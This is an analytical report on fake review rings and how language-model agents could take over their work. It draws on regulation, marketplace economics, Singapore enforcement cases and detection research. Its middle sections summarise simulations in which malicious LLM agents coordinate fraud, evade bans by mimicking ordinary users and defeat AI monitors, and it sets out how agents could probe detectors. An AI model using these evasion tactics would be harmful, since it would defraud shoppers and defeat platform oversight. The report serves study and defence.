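# Fake Review Rings and Seller Fraud Run by Language Model Agents: Which Detection Signals Survive

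## How fake reviews are bought, placed and paid for

Online marketplaces and review sites publish customers' ratings and comments on products, sellers, hotels and restaurants. Shoppers rely on these reviews because they cannot handle the goods before they pay, and a better rating also tends to raise a product in a marketplace's search results. Good reviews are therefore worth money to sellers, and a trade has developed to supply them. A fake review is one that does not report the honest experience of an independent customer, whether a person or software wrote it.

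Platforms detect fake reviews by looking for traces such as repeated wording, bursts of reviews, accounts that keep praising the same products, and devices and payment cards shared by several accounts. Many of these traces come from the limits of human labour. Language model agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing, buying and posting) can now do some of that labour. Whether a trace persists when agents do the work depends on what produced it.

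### What counts as fake

British and American regulators define fake reviews similarly. *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), covers any review that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". The US Federal Trade Commission's rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), covers reviews by people who do not exist, reviews by people who never used the product, and reviews that materially misrepresent the reviewer's experience with it. Both countries' rules also apply to middlemen who sell reviews. The CMA has moved to enforcement, and Taylor Wessing's *The CMA steps up its fight against fake reviews* (2026) describes five new investigations.

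A review can be paid for and still be legitimate. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) describes Amazon's Vine programme, which lets sellers send free items to invited reviewers, whom Amazon expects to write honestly. Readers know the item was free, and the reviewer is free to criticise it. FTC staff guidance permits incentives as long as the business does not require a particular sentiment in return. A business that pays for five-star reviews breaks the rule even if every reviewer discloses the payment.

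A biased review is not fake if it describes something that happened, whether the reviewer is a loyal fan of a brand or a guest who left a hotel early because it felt unsafe. FTC staff also distinguish experience from opinion. They say the rule on false reviews does not cover a reviewer who claims to like a product but secretly doesn't, because that reviewer has misstated an opinion.

Some customers write a review of a product they have used and ask a chatbot to tidy the prose. Amazon and Trustpilot say they allow AI-assisted reviews of genuine experience, while Yelp requires reviewers to write their own copy, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* Under this report's definition, such AI-assisted reviews are honest. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would therefore flag honest reviews written with a chatbot's help and miss every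 fake review that a person typed.

One of the trade's main products is the refunded review, where a seller reimburses a real shopper for buying a product and giving it five stars. Sources classify these reviews differently. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) calls them fake because the seller pays only for five stars and nobody discloses the payment, and adds that in many cases the reviewer has never opened the box. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* classifies them as "incentivized". The British consumer group Which? uses "fake" only for reviews with no first-hand experience behind them and calls incentivised ones misleading. Estimates of how many reviews are fake can differ because of these definitions alone. In this report, refunded five-star reviews count as fake because the seller set the rating before the shopper had tried the product.

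### One order, from seller to shopper

The buyer of fake reviews is usually a small merchant selling through someone else's marketplace. The merchant can hire a broker, who sells the reviews and supplies the accounts or people that post them. EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Claimed to Shut Down Fake Review Brokers But They Didn’t* describes a test in which a trade site for online merchants paid a broker $5 plus the price of the product and received access to a dashboard that tracked the order. Within days a customer had bought the item and left five stars, and the review was still up weeks later. This was one purchase from one broker, so it doesn't show how often the service works. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes specialised websites that coordinate people or bots for sellers in much the same way.

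The broker then recruits a shopper, often in a private Facebook group. Some sellers skip the broker and post their own requests in these groups. Sherry He and colleagues tracked the groups from March to October 2020 and found about 23 active on an average day, each with some 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day. Some people join several groups, so the member counts overlap. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them. Sellers wanted shoppers in the United States who already had an Amazon account and a history of reviews.

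The shopper then buys the product at full price, so that the platform will label the review a "verified purchase", meaning that the reviewing account bought the product there. After a delay, the shopper posts a five-star review, preferably with a long text and photographs, and shows it to the seller, who refunds the price through PayPal. About 15% of the products in the study also carried a commission, which averaged $6.24, so most shoppers were paid only with the free product.

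Amazon sees an ordinary-looking order, a real card, a real address and a review from an established customer. It does not see the Facebook messages in which the deal is made or the PayPal transfer that refunds the buyer. The verified-purchase label therefore does little to distinguish honest reviews from bought ones. Among the reviews He and colleagues followed, 98% of those Amazon later deleted were verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it kept.

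### Rings, brushing and attacks on competitors

A review ring is a set of accounts, run by one operator or recruited by one broker, that posts reviews to order. Shoppers recruited by the same broker form a ring even though they may never have met. Each has their own phone, home and payment card, and years of genuine shopping history.

Other rings consist of Sybil accounts, which look independent but are controlled by one operator. The operator has to create or acquire each account and give it a plausible history. These rings work best on sites that let people post reviews without buying anything. Operators tend to use an account that took effort to build for more than one client. *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes how Which? investigators reported suspicious profiles to Facebook and then saw some of them continue to review other businesses, with several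 appearing on a page that advertised bulldog puppies.

In brushing, the seller, or someone the seller hires, places sham orders for the seller's own goods through accounts they control. They sometimes send a worthless parcel to a stranger so that the platform records a delivery. Each sham order adds a sale to the product's record and makes a verified review possible. Brushing involves no real customer, whereas a recruited shopper receives the product and could form an opinion of it.

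Fake reviews can also be negative and target a rival, but He and colleagues saw none of these for sale in the Facebook groups. They argue that a seller who commissions a review of their own product gets most of the purchase price back from Amazon as revenue. To plant a verified one-star review on a competitor's product, the seller must pay the competitor in full, and the customers it scares off may buy from one of many other brands instead. Fake negative reviews make more economic sense where posting is free and there are few rivals, and hotels offer a good test of this.

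### Who cheats, and what it earns them

In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia and Tripadvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, while Tripadvisor accepted them from anyone. Because a gap between the sites could merely reflect different travellers, the economists compared the gap across hotels. They found that it was wider for hotels with more to gain from cheating and for the neighbours of such hotels. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on Tripadvisor, where the average hotel had 120 reviews in total, than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to a small-owner independent had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no neighbour. This method assumes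 that users of the two sites feel the same way about independent hotels.

Restaurants show a similar pattern. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied the roughly 16% of Yelp restaurant reviews that the site's own filter had marked as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had just received bad ones. Chains cheated less, and restaurants facing more competition received more unfavourable fake reviews.

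Amazon sellers who buy reviews look rather different from the businesses that do so on Yelp. Between October 2019 and June 2020, He et al. sent research assistants into the Facebook groups to record a quasi-random selection of about 1,500 of the products on offer. This let them observe sellers buying reviews, which earlier work had inferred. The products had an average rating of 4.4 stars when first seen in the groups, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and only 14% were rated below four stars. However, they were newer than their competitors, and their sales had been falling in the preceding weeks. Some of the contrast with Yelp may not be real, because a product's good rating may come from an earlier campaign that nobody observed.

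In the weeks after sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of weekly reviews nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from around 16 units a week to about 20. Sellers were also cutting prices and buying advertisements, so these figures alone cannot show that the fake reviews caused the increases.

In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted reviews on an unusual scale, which helped to separate the effect of fake reviews on sales from other causes. The sellers of 74 products had begun recruiting reviewers just before or during the purge, and the reviews they paid for brought no lasting increase in the count. This let He and colleagues use those products as a control group for 1,307 products whose sellers had recruited at other times, after matching the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews. They compared the groups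 by Amazon's sales rank, where a lower number means more sales. The control group's rank number rose by about 22%, in line with the slump that had led those sellers to recruit on Facebook, while the other group's fell by about 16%. Relative to the control group, that is a drop of about 31%. (The paper gives 45.5%, which is the same gap measured relative to the other group.) When the economists moved the purge date four weeks earlier or later as a check, the difference between the groups vanished. The control group is small, but the direction of the effect looks solid.

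The same study includes a simple calculation of when a purchased review pays for itself. Let λ be the gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. In categories where Amazon takes an 8% commission, the number of extra genuine sales that one fake review must bring in is

Q = (1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08).

The numerator is the cost of the fake review as a share of the price, and the denominator is the profit on a genuine sale. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the seller breaks even after 2.4 extra sales, but if it costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment, but it shows why buying fake reviews suits sellers of cheaply made goods with a good markup, which would often get disappointing reviews from honest buyers.

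Consistent with that account, ratings and sales fell after sellers stopped buying reviews, and ratings ended up lower than before the campaign. The share of one-star reviews grew, passing 20% within two months for products that had been on sale for fewer than 60 days when sellers began recruiting reviewers. Some economic models predict that good sellers will buy the most fake reviews, as a way to advertise products that customers will like. These results suggest the opposite, although some one-star reviewers may have been trying to lower an inflated average.

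Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products. Deletion took more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53, while the median campaign in the groups ran for six days. Despite the deletions, the products kept their improved place in search results for at least two months after recruiting ended, so a detector that catches fake reviews three months late leaves the seller with most of the profit.

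### Precision, recall and a small graph

Researchers judge detectors by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fraudulent, so a platform that relies on a detector with low precision punishes honest people. Recall is the share of fraudulent items that the detector flags, and when it is low, fraud gets through.

Many detectors work on a reviewer-product graph, a network with reviewers on one side, products on the other, and a link for each review. Here is an invented example with six reviewers, six products and thirteen links.

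| Reviewer | Lamp | Kettle | Scale | Mug | Tent | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Bob | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Cat | ● | ● | | | | |
| Dan | | | | | ● | ● |
| Eve | | | | | ● | ● |
| Fay | | | | ● | | |

Suppose the sellers of the lamp, the kettle and the scale all used one broker, who supplied Ann, Bob and Cat as reviewers. The mug's seller bought a review from Fay through someone else. Dan and Eve are honest campers who both reviewed the tent and the rope. A detector that flags any product sharing at least two reviewers with another product flags the lamp, kettle, scale, tent and rope. Three of those five are fraudulent, so precision is 60%. The detector finds three of the four fraudulent products, so recall is 75%. If the threshold is raised to three shared reviewers, only the lamp and kettle are flagged, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%.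 Both rules miss the mug because Fay has no other links in the graph.

Precision also falls as fraud becomes rarer, which makes published scores easy to misread. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) built a classifier from overlaps among reviewers. On products not used in training, it caught 79.7% of those that bought reviews and correctly cleared 83.9% of the rest. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 products had bought reviews, the classifier would catch about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 145 honest products, for a precision of a little over a third.

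### Why true labels are scarce

All of these scores depend on knowing which items are fraudulent. Usually only the seller and the shopper know about their deal, and they have every reason to hide it. A reader of the finished review has nothing to check it against. Researchers have worked around this problem in several ways, and each affects the resulting detectors.

Researchers can obtain known fake reviews by commissioning them. In 2011 Ott and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to write persuasive hotel reviews, and compared these with reviews they presumed truthful. The presumed truthful reviews included more about the layout of rooms and surroundings. But the hired writers had never visited the hotels, as Mayzlin and colleagues point out, whereas a hotel employee who writes a fake review knows the building. A detector trained on such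 data may therefore learn to recognize only fakes by people who have never visited the place they review.

Researchers can also treat the reviews a platform filters out as fake. Luca and Zervas did this with Yelp and supported it with data on businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting reviews in a sting. The proxy is reasonable for studying which restaurants cheat, but using it to build a better detector is close to circular, because a model trained on what the filter caught learns to imitate the filter. Fake reviews that the filter missed are labelled as honest in the training data.

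The hotel study uses no labels. It estimates how many more fake reviews one class of hotel has than another without classifying individual reviews, so it can show that cheating occurs but not which reviews a platform should delete.

Watching the market directly, as the Facebook studies did, comes closest to the truth, but it labels products rather than individual reviews. A seller seen recruiting reviewers also has real customers, and an outsider cannot tell which five-star reviews were bought. He et al. therefore designed their classifier to identify products that buy reviews, which they had observed directly. Their examples of honest products are less certain. The 2,714 comparison products came from the same search results as the products that bought reviews, and no research assistant had seen their sellers in the sampled groups. Some of those sellers may have been buying reviews elsewhere,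 so some of the classifier's recorded false positives may have been correct.

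## What language model agents take over, and when a signal survives

An "AI fake review" can involve generated text, an automated account or an agent, and each leaves different traces. With generated text, a person asks a language model for a review and posts it by hand. The person no longer has to write the review, and so isn't tempted to reuse old sentences, but still needs an account and spends time posting.

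Automated accounts are much older than language models. The software behind them logs in at set times and posts text supplied by its owner, which a person may have written. It usually follows a fixed script, so when a platform changes a form or deletes a batch of reviews, the script keeps running unchanged until someone rewrites it.

An agent sees the result of each step before choosing the next. If three of its ten reviews disappear, it can compare them with the seven that stayed and try something different. Many detectors work well only until fraudsters learn which signals the detectors use. *Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper by Domingos and colleagues, names fraud detection among the fields where a classifier's performance can fall quickly after deployment for this reason. Human rings learn too, but somebody has to notice the deletions, guess the cause and give the posters new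 instructions.

A ring can mix all of these. An investigator can recognise generated text without knowing who controls the account that posted it, or detect a script by its regular hours without knowing who wrote the reviews.

### Two cases from Singapore

On 30 September 2026, the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore announced action against a man who had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses. It was the commission's largest fake-review investigation so far by number of businesses, according to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026). The man, the sole director of a digital marketing company, started in 2023 or earlier and sold the reviews through two websites. The reviews appeared on Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Yelp, Trustpilot and Carousell, an online marketplace popular in Singapore.

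Clients bought packages of reviews, which the service posted at intervals. The websites had a rating calculator, and AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) also describes a dashboard where clients managed their ratings. The operator used AI to write reviews in varied styles with local details, then paid people he recruited on the messaging app Telegram to post them. If a platform removed reviews, he offered to replace up to 30% of them.

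So AI wrote the reviews and people posted them. The operator probably used people partly because recruits already had Google or Facebook accounts, phones and some history of ordinary use, which he would otherwise have had to fake. Human posters are also cheap. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) found six businesses that had used two suppliers of fake reviews, and *Inside Singapore's fake review trade* (Rahman, 2026) reported listings at S$1 to S$2 per review. These prices come from the wider trade and not necessarily from this operator, but they suggest that he would have saved little by having agents post the reviews.

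The replacement offer shows that the operator expected platforms to catch some of his reviews and treated the losses as a business expense. The cap limited his losses if a platform deleted most of an order. The offer doesn't show how many reviews the platforms removed.

The first phase of the investigation covered the operator and 47 clients. Forty-five of the clients admitted buying fake reviews and agreed to stop, to have the reviews removed and to display an apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. The other two declined the commission's terms and remain under investigation. The operator admitted generating the reviews, recruiting and paying people to post them, and taking steps to make the reviews look authentic. He also offered to give the proceeds to charity.

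Removing the reviews took longer than getting the confessions. AsiaOne's *Businesses apologise after consumer watchdog uncovers fake review operation* (2026) reports that one client, a funeral company, said four of its fake reviews were still visible on 30 September, although it had reported all of them. The company had resorted to replying publicly under each one to say that it did not come from a real customer.

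An earlier Singapore case involved no broker. In July 2025 the commission, then known as CCCS, published its findings in *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025), which describes two years of fake five-star reviews on Sgcarmart, a site for buying and selling cars. Lambency, a car-detailing business, posted the reviews under its real customers' names, with photographs and registration numbers of their cars, and used ChatGPT to write text that matched the service each customer had received. Posting was easy because Sgcarmart supplied a QR code that let anyone leave a review without an account.

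These reviews would have been hard to fault on their content because the customers, the cars and the work were all real. The scheme was exposed when a customer found a review under her own name that she had not written and complained. Seven others then confirmed that they had not written theirs either. Although ChatGPT had made each text different, the commission's algorithms also found large numbers of suspicious five-star reviews posted on certain dates. Sgcarmart told the commission it was considering checks by text message or email.

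ChatGPT's contribution here is easy to overstate, because a business that controls the page, or can post without an account, needs little help to fake reviews. In the commission's only earlier fake-review case, a furniture seller published fake five-star reviews on its own website between November 2022 and August 2023. ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection agencies, summarises that case in *Investigation into fake customer reviews by CCCS*, which does not mention AI.

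### What simulated rings do

Neither of these operators appears to have used agents to plan or adapt. The clearest evidence on groups of agents that plan and adapt comes from simulations, including two by overlapping teams at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (July 2025), Ren, Xie and colleagues filled a simulated platform with 900 benign agents and 100 malicious ones. They ran two separate settings, a social network where the malicious agents spread misinformation and a shop where they promoted dishonest sellers. In some runs a leader agent assigned tasks to the other malicious agents, while in runs without a leader each malicious agent could recognise its partners' activity and decide whether to join in. Agents kept notes on what had worked and shared them with the group.

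In the shop, buyers could buy a product, review something they had bought, follow a seller or do nothing. Sellers could change their prices and production costs, and lower costs stood for lower quality. The researchers told the malicious buyers to give bad products high scores and good products low ones. They measured success by the sales, revenue and profit that dishonest sellers made from benign buyers, so a ring could not inflate its results by buying from itself. Groups without a leader did better on these measures and also spread more misinformation in the other setting.

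Ren and colleagues attribute this to variety. Agents without a leader tried more things, while those with one converged on similar behaviour. If that held for real rings, leaderless ones would be both more profitable and harder to detect by looking for accounts that behave alike. Another possible explanation is that the leader was a poor manager. Most runs used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model even when the study appeared, and its limits showed in the shop. One dishonest seller agent had a key rack that cost $9.20 to make and was priced at $23. The agent described the margin as low and raised the price to $25 to increase sales.

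The study's best-known result concerns bans in the misinformation setting. The researchers divided the 1,000 agents into ten groups and had GPT-4 inspect the groups in turn, removing any agent it judged harmful. GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second inspection to 91.3% by the tenth. After bans, the surviving malicious agents received a prompt that listed the banned accounts and their recent actions and instructed them to avoid similar behaviour. The survivors then began to imitate ordinary users.

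Those accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because only one agent in ten was malicious and a detector that flagged nobody would have been right about 90% of the time. If a group of 100 contained ten malicious agents, an accuracy of 94.7% would mean about five mistakes, so the detector would have caught at least about half of the ten. At 91.3%, it would have made about nine mistakes and may have caught only one. The 3.4-point drop in accuracy could therefore correspond to a much larger drop in recall, and the researchers do report that recall fell.

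The agents tried to evade bans because the researchers told them to. This setup is not entirely artificial, because a real operator also knows which accounts have stopped working and what they had been doing. The study's focus on misinformation is a bigger problem for applying it to reviews. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to judge whether a user was spreading misinformation, and their instructions for avoiding bans also concerned misinformation. The study describes no equivalent detector for the shop. It gives some reason to expect that agents posting reviews could adapt to bans, but it did not measure how well they would.

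In the shop, product warnings gave the clearest result of any countermeasure. Halfway through the run, the researchers attached a warning to every dishonest seller's products, and those sellers' profits stopped growing. A platform could do this only if it already knew who all the dishonest sellers were. General advice to buyers to be careful helped less.

In November 2025 a related team, Ren, Zheng and colleagues, published *When AI Agents Collude Online*, which simulated 28 types of financial fraud. Agents attract victims with public posts, win their trust in private messages and ask for money. The standard set-up had ten malicious agents and 100 benign ones. Malicious agents running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 17 of the 100 benign agents when they could not confer privately, and 41 when they had a private channel for sharing information and plans.

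The team also compared models in the malicious role. Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind most of the July results, defrauded only 2% of the benign agents. More capable models generally did better, but not always. This suggests that the July study understates what a ring could do with a more capable model. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable than any in either study. Safety training did little to prevent the fraud. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but the other models almost never refused.

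Better models also help defend against fraud. When DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudster, 11% of targets running on Qwen2.5-32B lost money, compared with 1% of those running on DeepSeek-V3. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 monitored the agents' public behaviour and banned suspicious accounts. This cut the share of victims from 15% to 3%, catching about three-quarters of the malicious agents without flagging any benign ones. However, one agent in eleven was malicious, and perfect precision is much harder to maintain where fraud is rarer and honest users behave more oddly than simulated ones.

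Warnings lowered the share of victims from 15% to 10%, but the success rate within private chats rose from 45.8% to 50%. Ren and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the agents adapted, but with only 100 possible victims, a handful of conversations could account for it.

The agents that colluded most effectively also shared victims and interacted with one another more often, which helps detection. Of the victims DeepSeek-R1 agents contacted, 41% had dealt with at least two of them, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3 agents, which were less effective at fraud. DeepSeek-R1 agents also commented on one another's posts more often. A ring that avoided these overlaps would be harder to find, but it would lose some of the benefit of working together.

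Both simulations leave out most of what makes a real marketplace expensive to cheat. In the July shop, an agent buys something with a single command and needs no payment card, device or delivery address. The November study does not involve reviews. Other market simulations, such as the one in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), examine dishonest sellers. These experiments are good evidence that agents can coordinate and change tactics, but they only weakly indicate whether a ring of agents could make money on Amazon.

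### The ring's work, task by task

Writing is the task that AI has most clearly taken over, since both Singapore operators used it for this. A model can write a hundred reviews in different styles, but it has no first-hand knowledge of the product. The car-detailing business supplied it with facts about each customer's visit. A broker who has never seen the client's premises can supply far less, so the model has to write vaguely or invent details. How well software can recognise the resulting text is a separate question.

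Agents could also keep up personas. In both simulations, each agent had an age, a gender and a personality, and the July agents also had a long-term memory of what they had done. A person who runs 50 accounts will eventually forget which one has a toddler and which one is allergic to nuts, but an agent with good records can avoid this. The most common faults among the November agents included repeating steps, not noticing when to stop and drifting away from the task, any of which could make an account look odd over several months. Newer models probably make these mistakes less often, but no model can give a new account five years of past purchases. The operator has to wait, buy an old account or recruit someone who owns one.

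A ring hardly needs a language model to pace its reviews. The Singapore service sold packages of reviews posted at intervals, which ordinary scheduling software can manage. The simulations add little evidence on pacing because the researchers fixed how often malicious agents could act so that they would not stand out. Choosing a believable pace is harder because it depends on how many people are buying the product. A seller can give the broker that figure, but a ring attacking a competitor has to guess it.

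People posted the reviews in the big Singapore case, but an agent that can use a web browser can also fill in a review form. Sgcarmart's form would have been an easy target because it didn't require an account. On other platforms, someone has to provide the agent with an account that the platform trusts, and perhaps a phone number to receive a code.

An agent can put a product in a basket and go through the checkout, but the order still needs money, a card that a bank has issued to somebody, and an address that can receive a parcel. Using one card for 50 accounts links them. A broker who uses agents therefore still needs shoppers with established accounts.

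Agents may help a broker most in recruiting such shoppers. The work is mostly messaging: finding people, explaining the terms, checking that the review has gone up and arranging the refund. Ren and colleagues found that persistence helped in a harder task, persuading simulated users to hand over money. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8% of conversations limited to five rounds and in 60.2% of those that could run to 40. Real people may be harder to persuade than language models, but recruits who want a free product don't need to be deceived. A ring that used agents as managers and people as posters could coordinate cheaply and still have real phones, cards and shopping histories, which would make it harder to detect than a ring that relied on software alone.

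Replacing removed reviews combines several of these jobs. An agent can check a product page every hour, notice that a review has gone and order another. It can also look for a pattern in the removals, as the July agents did after bans. Writing a replacement takes almost no effort, and the ring can try again from the same account unless the platform closed that account when it deleted the review, in which case the ring has to find a new one.

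### A test for survival

A signal survives if hiding it costs the fraudster more than the fraud earns, spoils what the client paid for, or requires information the fraudster lacks. Other signals stop working against a ring that makes an effort to hide them, but they can still be worth keeping because many fraudsters are careless and will keep posting 20 reviews in an afternoon.

The idea of measuring a detector by the cost of evading it comes from research on spam filters. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, considered an attacker who has a preferred message and must alter it to get past a filter. Applied to reviews, let x⁰ describe the ring's preferred plan as a list of measurable features, such as reviews per day and accounts per phone, and let x describe a disguised plan. In the simplest version, the cost of the disguise is

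a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the smallest value of a(x) among all the plans that the detector lets through. If it exceeds the profit from the order, a rational ring turns the order down.

Suppose a broker expects to make $100 from an order, before paying for any disguise. The broker would prefer to post ten reviews a day and run five accounts on each phone. The platform adds these two numbers and flags any total above six, so the ring has to cut its total from 15 to 6. Running one fewer account per phone costs $40 in extra phones. Posting one fewer review per day costs $15 when a person has to track the longer schedule. The cheapest disguise is to slow down to one review a day, which costs 9 × $15 = $135, so the broker refuses the order.

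Now suppose an agent keeps the schedule at $1 per step, so the same disguise costs $9. The ring gets through with five accounts still on every phone, even though phones cost as much as before. Because the platform adds the two features into one score, the ring can make up for a trace that is expensive to hide by hiding one that is cheap to hide. If the platform instead flags any plan with more than two accounts per phone, whatever the pace, the ring has to pay 3 × $40 = $120, with or without an agent. When agents make some signals cheap to hide, a platform therefore needs to reconsider how it combines signals as well as which ones it uses.

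One fair objection to the cost condition is that the cost per order can fall. Phones bought for one order can be reused for the next, and an operator with 100 clients can spread the expense until $120 of hardware adds very little to each order. Sellers also differ in what a better rating is worth to them, so a cost that deters one may not deter another. However, the ring saves this money only by using the same phones and accounts for many clients, which links products that have nothing else in common. The platform can use those links if it looks for them across clients rather than one product at a time.

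The condition about spoiling the product reflects a trade-off that some game-theoretic models of evasion include, in which the attacker loses something by moving away from the most effective attack. For reviews, simple arithmetic shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a business has n honest reviews with an average of r stars and wants an average of t, on a site that displays the plain average. If the fake reviews average s stars, the number it needs is

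k = n(t − r) / (s − t).

A business with 100 reviews averaging 4.0 stars needs 43 five-star reviews to reach 4.3. If the ring mixes in an equal number of four-star reviews to avoid an unusual run of perfect scores, the fake reviews average 4.5 stars and the business needs 150 of them. That is three and a half times as many, which costs more and makes the volume easier to notice.

Clients can be flexible about what they buy. The Singapore businesses accepted reviews that arrived over time, and one that had hoped for 4.3 stars may settle for 4.2. Clients also can't always tell when disguising the reviews has made them less effective, and a broker who has already been paid may not care. So a signal is more likely to survive if it depends on something every client needs, rather than on the client being in a hurry or insisting on five stars. Every client needs the fake reviews to appear on its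 own page and, on balance, to favour it.

The condition about information depends on a ring seeing only part of what the platform sees. The ring doesn't know how honest customers' devices behave, how those customers browse before they buy, or where the platform sets its thresholds. Lowd and Meek wrote their paper partly because they thought it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that an attacker knows the filter perfectly.

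They also showed that an attacker's ignorance of a filter may not protect it for long, because the attacker can send test messages, see which ones get through and learn enough to build an effective attack. They gave efficient methods for doing this to linear classifiers, which add up weighted features much as the platform in the example does, and tested the methods on spam data. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the result to a broader family of detectors and shows that the attacker can find a disguise that changes nearly as little as possible without reconstructing the detector. Finding one need not take a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of features, as reconstruction can. Agents suit this kind of probing because they can keep varying one thing at a time and recording the results.

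A ring testing a review site learns much less than the attacker in these models, who already knows which features the filter measures and finds out at once whether each test has passed. On Amazon, where He and colleagues found that the median deletion took 53 days, a review that is still up after a week may have passed or may not have been deleted yet. The ring also risks an account with each test. A platform could make testing even less informative by deleting reviews in batches at irregular intervals, but sellers would keep profiting from the reviews in the meantime. A better option is to stop counting a suspect review toward the rating and search ranking immediately and delete it later. The seller then gains little from the review, and the ring learns little from seeing it on the page, although a seller who watches the average rating closely may still work out what has happened.

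## What the text of a review gives away

Researchers have worked extensively on detecting fraud from text alone because anyone can read a review, while only the platform can see the account, device and payment behind it. They have looked for four different signals, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

Copied wording is text that two or more reviews share, so a detector can find it only by comparing reviews. The style of deception consists of habits people show when describing something that never happened, such as piling up superlatives. The style of a machine consists of statistical regularities in how a language model chooses words, which appear whether or not the content is true. Missing first-hand detail means that the review lacks facts a writer would know from using the product or visiting the place.

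Suppose a broker needs reviews of a kettle. If the broker posts one paragraph under 20 names, the reviews will have the same wording. A review by someone hired to imagine owning the kettle may show the style of deceptive writing and will probably lack first-hand detail. A language model's review will probably lack that detail too, and it will have a machine-written style. A shopper who was refunded for the kettle, but has used it and writes her own review, may leave no signal at all. Honest customers who ask a chatbot to tidy their prose will also produce reviews with a machine-written style.

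### Copied wording

Jindal and Liu (2008), in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, made the first large study of fake reviews. They collected 5.8 million reviews from Amazon in 2006, read a large number of them, and found that they could not reliably pick out the dishonest ones. So they looked for copies instead. They broke each review into pairs of neighbouring words. If A and B are the sets of word pairs in two reviews, the similarity of the reviews is

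J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of pairs that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. They counted two reviews as duplicates if the score was at least 0.9.

A customer who clicks the submit button twice creates an innocent duplicate, so Jindal and Liu set aside copies by the same account on the same product. That left 55,319 duplicate reviews, a little under 1% of the total. In 50,869 of these, one account had reused its text on different products. The rest were copies across accounts, 3,067 of them on the same product and 1,383 on different products.

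A small edit is enough to defeat this measure. "This kettle boils fast and looks great" and "this kettle boils quickly and looks great" share four of their eight distinct word pairs, so they score 0.5. In a 100-word review with no repeated pairs, three scattered substitutions bring the score below 0.9. Copies were common in 2006 because rewriting the same praise 50 times is tedious for a person, but a language model can do it with almost no effort, and the Singapore operator's reviews were already varied in style. Copied wording therefore fails as a signal against a ring that makes even a slight effort, though checking for it takes so little computation that a platform has no reason to stop.

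Jindal and Liu also used the duplicates as training examples, hoping to find fakes that weren't duplicates. Using only features of the text, their classifier scored a random duplicate higher than a random other review 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding information about the reviewer, the product, the rating and readers' feedback raised this to 78%. The text features were crude, such as the share of capital letters and of words like "great" and "poor", so the result left open whether a closer analysis of the text would do better.

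### The style of deception

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) seemed to show that the text of a review could give it away as fake. They paid 400 online workers a dollar each to write a glowing review of one of 20 Chicago hotels, as if the hotel's marketing department had asked for it. They compared these with 400 five-star Tripadvisor reviews of the same hotels, leaving out first-time reviewers because they thought they were more likely to be frauds.

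Three students who judged 160 of the reviews got between 53% and 62% right. Their mistakes were mostly fake reviews they took for real, and one student called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake when half were.

Software did far better. Ott and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which adds up the weights of the words and word pairs in a review and labels the review by whether the total is above or below a threshold. They tested it only on hotels it had not seen in training. It was right 88.4% of the time with single words alone, and 89.8% with word pairs and a set of psychological word categories.

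The weights for "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location" counted towards a review being truthful, while those for "luxury", "vacation" and "my husband" counted towards it being fake. The fakes also used "I" more often, perhaps because the writers wanted to stress that they had been there. Ott and colleagues concluded that fake reviews resemble imaginative writing and that liars find it hard to make up spatial detail. But the workers had never stayed at the hotels, so the experiment can't separate the style of deception from a lack of first-hand detail.

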